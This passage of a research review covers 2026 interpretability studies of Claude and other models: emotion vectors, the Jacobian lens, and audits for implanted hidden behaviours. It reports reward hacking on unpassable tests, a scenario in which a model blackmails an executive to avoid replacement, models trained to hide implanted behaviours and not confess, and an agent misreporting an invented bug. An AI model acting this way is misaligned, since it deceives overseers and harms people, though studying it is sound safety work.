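The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors respond whether that emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. To look for a lasting emotion that a speaker hides, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters hiding their feelings. It identified the hidden emotion in 76% of new examples, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues, so they don't treat its score as evidence of a lasting hidden emotion.

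### Steering the model's preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, including "be trusted with something important to someone" and helping to defraud elderly people. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, and summarized the choices with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and the fraud scored 583.

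They then measured how strongly the words describing each activity activated each vector. Activation of "blissful" correlated at 0.71 with the preference scores, and activation of "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations could arise even if the vectors didn't affect the choices, since a description of something pleasant might activate "blissful" while the model chose for another reason.

The researchers therefore added one vector at a time to the hidden states for half of the activities and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

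Across the 35 vectors the researchers tested, the correlation measured from the model's ordinary activations, without steering, predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the model uses the concepts these vectors represent. However, the steering was strong, at half the typical length of a hidden state, and may have changed how the model understood an activity as well as how much the model favored it.

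### Cheating without emotional wording

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Sonnet 4.5 on seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could either say so or cheat by passing the tests in a way that defeated their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

In one task, the model had to write a function to add up a list of numbers. One test allowed a ten-thousandth of a second to add 100,000 numbers, and Python's built-in function took about five times as long. But the numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a short formula could give their sum. A function that checked a few numbers and then applied the formula would pass the tests but give wrong sums for some other lists.

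Without steering, the model cheated on this task 30% of the time. Steering it toward "desperate" or away from "calm", at 5% of the typical length of a hidden state, made it cheat every time. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction reduced the rate to zero. The table shows approximate cheating rates for all seven tasks at twice that strength.

| Vector | Steering away from it | Steering toward it |
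|---|---|---|
| desperate | 5% | 70% |
| calm | 65% | 10% |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change for "desperate" as a fourteen-fold increase. That figure compares the two extremes, so the increase over the unsteered model is smaller.

In the researchers' example, a model steered toward "desperate" produced businesslike text. It wrote that the built-in function was fast, found that the last test still failed, looked at the test inputs and applied the formula as a shortcut. The researchers found "no clearly visible signs of desperation or emotion". Steering away from "calm" led to the same shortcut, but with much more visible agitation. That transcript included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", a passage about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and a celebratory emoji when the tests passed.

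Someone counting emotional words would have found the agitation in one transcript and nothing in the other. However, Sofroniew and colleagues don't report how many of the "desperate" transcripts lacked emotional wording, and visible signs generally increased with stronger steering. The text could also contain subtler traces. A good way to check would be to train a classifier to tell steered from unsteered transcripts, using only those in which the model cheated.

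The researchers added the desperation in these experiments by steering. In a transcript without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as tests failed, stayed active while the model considered the shortcut, and became less active once the tests passed. This pattern and the drop in cheating when the researchers subtracted the vector suggest that the vector's activity contributes to cheating even without steering, subject to the usual limits of steering experiments.

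A second test used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering and 72% of the time when steered toward "desperate". Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the increase depends on which emotion vector is used. In this scenario, steering toward "desperate" did make the model's reasoning sound frantic.

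Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of behavior that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares their findings with research on human emotion and finds only partial support. The paper notes that the neural signatures of human emotions vary, but Claude's representations are consistent and discrete. It also argues that emotions in animals reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors do not. The dispute is about whether "emotion" is the right word, and doesn't change the finding that the "desperate" vector raises the rate of cheating.

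### The Jacobian lens

Emotion vectors, like probes, require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead start from the model's whole vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens estimates which tokens a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

A small change to the hidden state at one position affects the final hidden states at that position and every later one. A Jacobian is a matrix that records the size of these effects. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

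J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final hidden state at the same or a later position. To read a particular hidden state h, they compute

token scores = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h))

The model uses the matrix W to turn its final hidden state into a score for each token. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

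Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects that occur in only one context. Suppose moving a hidden state in one direction raises the scores of "Spanish" and "Madrid" by 3 each in a travel article. In a grammar lesson, the same change raises "Spanish" by 3 but lowers "Madrid" by 1. The average is 3 for "Spanish" and 1 for "Madrid", so the Jacobian lens associates the direction mainly with "Spanish". An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the hidden state. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives more meaningful results in earlier layers.

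The lens also provides one vector for each token. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a hidden state by adding up a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. A hidden state's J-space component is the sum closest to it, which amounts to the part that the lens can express in words. Without a limit on the number of vectors, these sums could reconstruct almost any hidden state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions.

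### A spider that never appears

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the hidden state's coordinates for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything outside those two directions unchanged, and the model answered "6".

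On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the exchange made the corresponding new answer the most likely 70% of the time. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model uses the unstated concept before it has worked out the answer, and that the exchange doesn't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer "8".

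A word can also affect the text before the model writes that word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" as the model began the next line, which ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the concept "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light" instead, so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

The lens sometimes shows a reaction that the model never expresses. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose the option the model normally rejects. "BUT" then ranked highly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team. Its answer ignored them, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud".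 These examples are weaker evidence than the spider experiment because the researchers read the hidden states without changing them.

### Spanish text and French answers

The same internal concept can affect one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages, each followed by a question or an instruction. In the hidden states for the question, they replaced the concept of the passage's language with that of a different language. The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage.

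| Task | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

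The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages. Before the exchange, the name of the language appeared about equally often in the lens for all of these tasks. A probe would probably have found it in every case, but the model relied on this representation only to name the language or reason about it. Anyone who claims that a model uses a representation therefore has to specify the task.

The exchange did not change the hidden states for the passage, so the model could still have used them to continue in Spanish. But those states were also available when the model named an author, and its answer followed the altered concept.

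Line length gave a similar result. Language models can track the number of characters in a line to place line breaks. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", although the model never wrote the number. Asking about something can therefore bring it into the J-space.

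### How much of a concept the model can put into words

To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the model's hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated each vector with 16 token vectors. This approximation, the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. A concept vector of length 10 would have a J-space component of length about 2.5 and a remainder of length about 9.7.

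The small J-space component had most of the effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another. Swapping only the J-space components put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainders, though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. When they also kept the new concept from entering the J-space later in the network, the 5% rate fell to zero.

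For questions with an unstated step, the difference was smaller. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainders changed it in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers blocked the route through the J-space.

If this holds more generally, a model's text is a selective sample of its internal content for two reasons. Most of a concept's representation may be in a form that the model can't report, and the model writes only a little of what it could report. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 token vectors are meaningfully active, but the model produces one token at a time. The prompt strongly affects which concepts appear in its answers, so a count of themes could miss concepts that the answers depend on. For example, a count of themes in answers to the question about legs would miss "spider".

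Content that the model doesn't name can still leave traces in the text. A reader can see that the continued passage is in Spanish, and a program could estimate the line length from the line breaks. A topic model would miss the line length because it ignores line breaks.

Letting the model write out its reasoning can also bring more of this content into the text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. This badly impaired Sonnet 4.5 on questions with unstated steps but hardly affected simple classification. It also impaired performance on math problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states.

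The researchers ran a more direct test of the link between what a model could say and how it behaves. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions about its principles and trained it only on suitable answers to those questions. They then tested it without interruptions, asking for progress reports in situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real.

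After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" were more active in the lens. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. Training the model on what it would say if asked therefore changed its behavior even without the question, and most of that change depended on concepts detectable with the lens.

### Limits and outside commentary

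The 6–7% figure is a share of variance, not of meaning, and it depends on how many token vectors the approximation uses, so it doesn't show that the other 93% of a concept is impossible to put into words. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. If the model can describe such a concept in a sentence, some of the 93% that the lens misses could still be reportable.

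Gurnee and colleagues list several other limits. The lens produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or several. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and in roughly the first third of the network most are noise. The researchers can't predict which tasks depend on the J-space. Monitoring it might also miss some harmful plans, since a well-practiced behavior could bypass it as the line breaks do.

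Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. They call the study a landmark and see close parallels with human consciousness, including that only a small share of information is available for report and that this information is used in flexible reasoning.

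They also point out differences between the brain and a language model. Feedback loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, while information in a language model passes through the layers once per token. Human working memory holds three or four items, far fewer than the 25 active tokens, although many of those tokens describe the same idea. In a later experiment with lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words at a time.

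Dehaene and Naccache also warn about self-reports. People often give false explanations of their own behavior, and earlier research at Anthropic found that a model's description of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to its actual computation. Asking a model about its internal processes may reveal some concepts that its ordinary text omits, but the answer can be wrong.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks there is overwhelming evidence for a shared internal store of intermediate concepts. Nanda has no strong opinion on the comparison with consciousness, and the experiments with spiders and Spanish passages don't depend on that comparison.

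Nanda's team tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. The lens worked on tests with several languages and with misspelled words. Swapping the concepts the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. On questions with an unstated step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda says could be due to experimental error or the weaker model. The main idea has some support outside Claude, but the evidence that unstated concepts guide reasoning still comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

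Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations but less reliable for confirming them, and expects it to produce many false positives. It was useful in the case of the fabricated search results, where Nanda would not have guessed from the answer alone that the model had recognized a prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate it through the material it reads).

Nanda is more skeptical about an experiment with a version of the blackmail scenario. Without any intervention, 71% of Sonnet 4.5's responses described the situation as a test, and none attempted blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", only 3% of responses described it as a test, and 13 of 180 attempted blackmail. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped prevent blackmail. But the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing those words,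 which would affect everything it wrote next. A fairer comparison would use only responses that never mention a test, with and without the intervention.

The Qwen experiments also revealed a concept that would be hard to find with an English vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognized the pun, but when Nanda's team steered away from these tokens, it was more likely to respond with nutritional advice. The results are preliminary, and steering may have impaired the model in other ways. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations, but the lens would not show them if no single token expressed the idea.

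## Searching for hidden behaviors with and without access to activations

Researchers can compare text and activations directly by implanting a behavior in a model and seeing which tools help an investigator find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

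### How AuditBench works

The team implanted each behavior in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained others on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model that had the behavior, and these models then played the part of PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to. One method had them imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the other also penalized confessions. With 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them, and two ways of discouraging confessions, the team produced 56 models.

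The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

Three text-based tools gave the agent more control than a chat window does. The agent could write the first words of the model's reply, have the model write a user's message, or have the model continue raw text without a chat template. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results.

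The five activation-based tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states.

### Success rates

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three text-based tools made no difference without scaffolding (34.5–35.0%). Scaffolding raised success to 58.0% for continuing raw text, 53.2% for writing user messages and 51.6% for starting the reply. These were the three best results overall.

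The effect of the activation-based tools depended on how the model had learned its behavior and how it had learned to hide it.

| Behavior implanted with | Training against confessions | Average change with activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | imitation only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | imitation only | about 0 (roughly 34% either way) |
| Documents | confessions penalized | −3.5 points |
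| Conversations | confessions penalized | −3.8 points |

The text-based tools also did best on models trained on documents, where scaffolded text continuation succeeded 83–87% of the time. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may write another one when asked to continue raw text. No tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and penalized for confessing.

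The comparison also favored the scaffolded text tools, which ran many varied prompts and let the agent suggest what they should cover. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle gave the agent fixed results from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger the hidden behavior. Since the text-based tools didn't help without scaffolding either, the helper model may have mattered more than the kind of evidence. Giving the activation-based tools the same helper would make the comparison fairer.

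### Why the right clue may not help

An activation-based tool sometimes made a large difference. One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with either of two scaffolded text tools.

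Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the agent's guesses, for three reasons:

- The agent underused some tools. It never tried the unscaffolded text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- Misleading results distracted it. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. Honesty steering reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%.
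- The agent failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool can lower the success rate even if it usually reveals the right clue. Suppose chat alone succeeds 35% of the time. The tool reveals the clue in 80% of runs, but the agent turns it into a correct guess in only a fifth of those, or 16% of all runs. Suppose also that reading the tool's output halves the chance of success through chat, to 17.5%. If the two routes are independent, the overall success rate is 1 − 0.84 × 0.825, or about 31%.

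### Discovery and explanation

A correct guess in AuditBench is a tendency claim, such as "this model praises Anthropic researchers' work and treats other people's normally". The results show that text can be better than current activation-based tools for discovering tendencies, but not how the model represents Anthropic, praise or researchers, because the agent didn't have to find that out. Similarly, readers could recognize the villainous answers in emergent misalignment from text alone, but researchers needed steering to connect them to the toxic persona feature.

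Text-based methods also can't find a tendency that never appears in the text they examine. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and a program embedded and clustered the lists. In the other, a separate reader model with an SAE processed the replies. Both methods used only the text produced by the compared models.

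The two methods performed about equally well overall. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers. Neither detected that another model assumed its user was a woman, because that model's replies to the prompts used never revealed the assumption.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models secretly favored a particular person or group. Five text-based techniques detected the favoritism in 0% of attempts until the auditors knew whom the model favored, even when they knew what triggered the behavior. Activation-based tools might not have done better, but this result shows that AuditBench's high success rates don't apply to every hidden behavior.

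*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools help an agent work out the rule behind a model's decisions. The researchers trained 720 small models to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten properties. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the properties. Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, some learned to give false reasons, and some learned no explanations. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, inferred a rule, and predicted the model's answers to 90 other questions.

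| Information in addition to the ten answers | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's reasons, when prompted for them | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SAE | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, they were at least as useful as any internal tool. When they weren't, only gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each property influences the answer, gave a consistent advantage. Zhong and colleagues found that logit lens scores depended mainly on which property the tool was measuring. Whether that property was part of the hidden rule accounted for only 2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 56% for the best gradient-based tool. The logit lens could therefore show that a model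 represented a car's color even if color had no effect on its decision. In that case, an encoding claim about color would be true but a use claim would be false.

### Whether implanted behaviors are realistic

The models in these contests learned their behaviors through narrow fine-tuning, which focuses on one behavior. Real models acquire behaviors during much broader training, so their hidden states may differ.

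*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers used seven methods to train 61 small models to do things such as recommend Italian food or mention submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often.

Even so, internal tools worked much better on some models than on others. Activation oracles revealed the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in "student" models that had learned it by imitating those models' replies. The behavior was also often harder to detect when the researchers added it to the data for a normal stage of post-training, which is more realistic. Models with nearly the same tendency can therefore differ greatly in how easily a tool can detect it from their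 hidden states.

Narrow training may also make detection harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reexamined 19 of these models. The logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their original general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Fine-tuning that damages a model might therefore make a behavior harder to find with the logit lens, though the correlation doesn't prove this. It is unclear whether AuditBench makes activation-based tools look better or worse than they would on natural behaviors.

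### Predicting the effect of changing a prompt

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary models rather than in models with implanted behaviors. They tested explanations by changing the prompt, since a good explanation should help someone predict which changes will affect the behavior.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second. For the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this mistake about the range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently treated the first input as an upper limit because of the original names.

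An automated process produced many such cases:

1. The model answered thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model looked for unexpected behavior that occurred in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt.
3. An agent proposed causes and tested them with several changes to the prompt, collecting 30 new replies each time.
4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

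Each test item claimed that a particular change would affect the behavior. The researchers counted a claim as true if the change shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the shift was no more than 15. After removing vague, confounded or unrepeatable cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to an activation-based tool, either an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes a hidden state in words and is trained to write descriptions from which another model can reconstruct that state.

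The table shows ranking scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's score much worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about a second model, Qwen3 8B.

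The tools made some predictions better and others worse. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" although the user hadn't named anyone. It had copied the name from the default settings of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that default.

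Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. In a subset of the data, the causal relationship appeared explicitly in the NLA's output for only 3 of 479 true claims. By contrast, an implanted behavior often shows up in activations as a concept with no obvious reason to be there, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. Such a concept is easier to notice than the reason a model misread something in the prompt.

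An activation-based tool might still be useful for suggesting explanations, which a predictor can test. To examine this, the researchers took four explanations that an earlier study found with an NLA. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause. For every behavior, the correct cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The models came up with these explanations without needing activations. However, the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

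The predictors could only read activations, so the study isn't evidence against steering. If they had been able to change activations or prompts, they could have come close to running the experiment themselves.

Changing a prompt also gives different causal evidence from changing a hidden state. The randomNum experiment shows that the names of the inputs affect Gemma's answer, but it doesn't show how Gemma represents those names or which internal computation goes wrong.

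### What better tools could add

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed an NLA that uses activations from many layers and earlier positions. It outperformed the standard version on most of their tests, but was no better at determining whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, which also depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened, or that the information may be present but an NLA's training doesn't reward describing it.

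NLAs can reveal information that a model has trouble reporting. Qwen3 8B usually judged the native language of an English essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, using only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. An activation-based tool that helps a weak reader may therefore add little for an investigator who can already infer the same information from the text.
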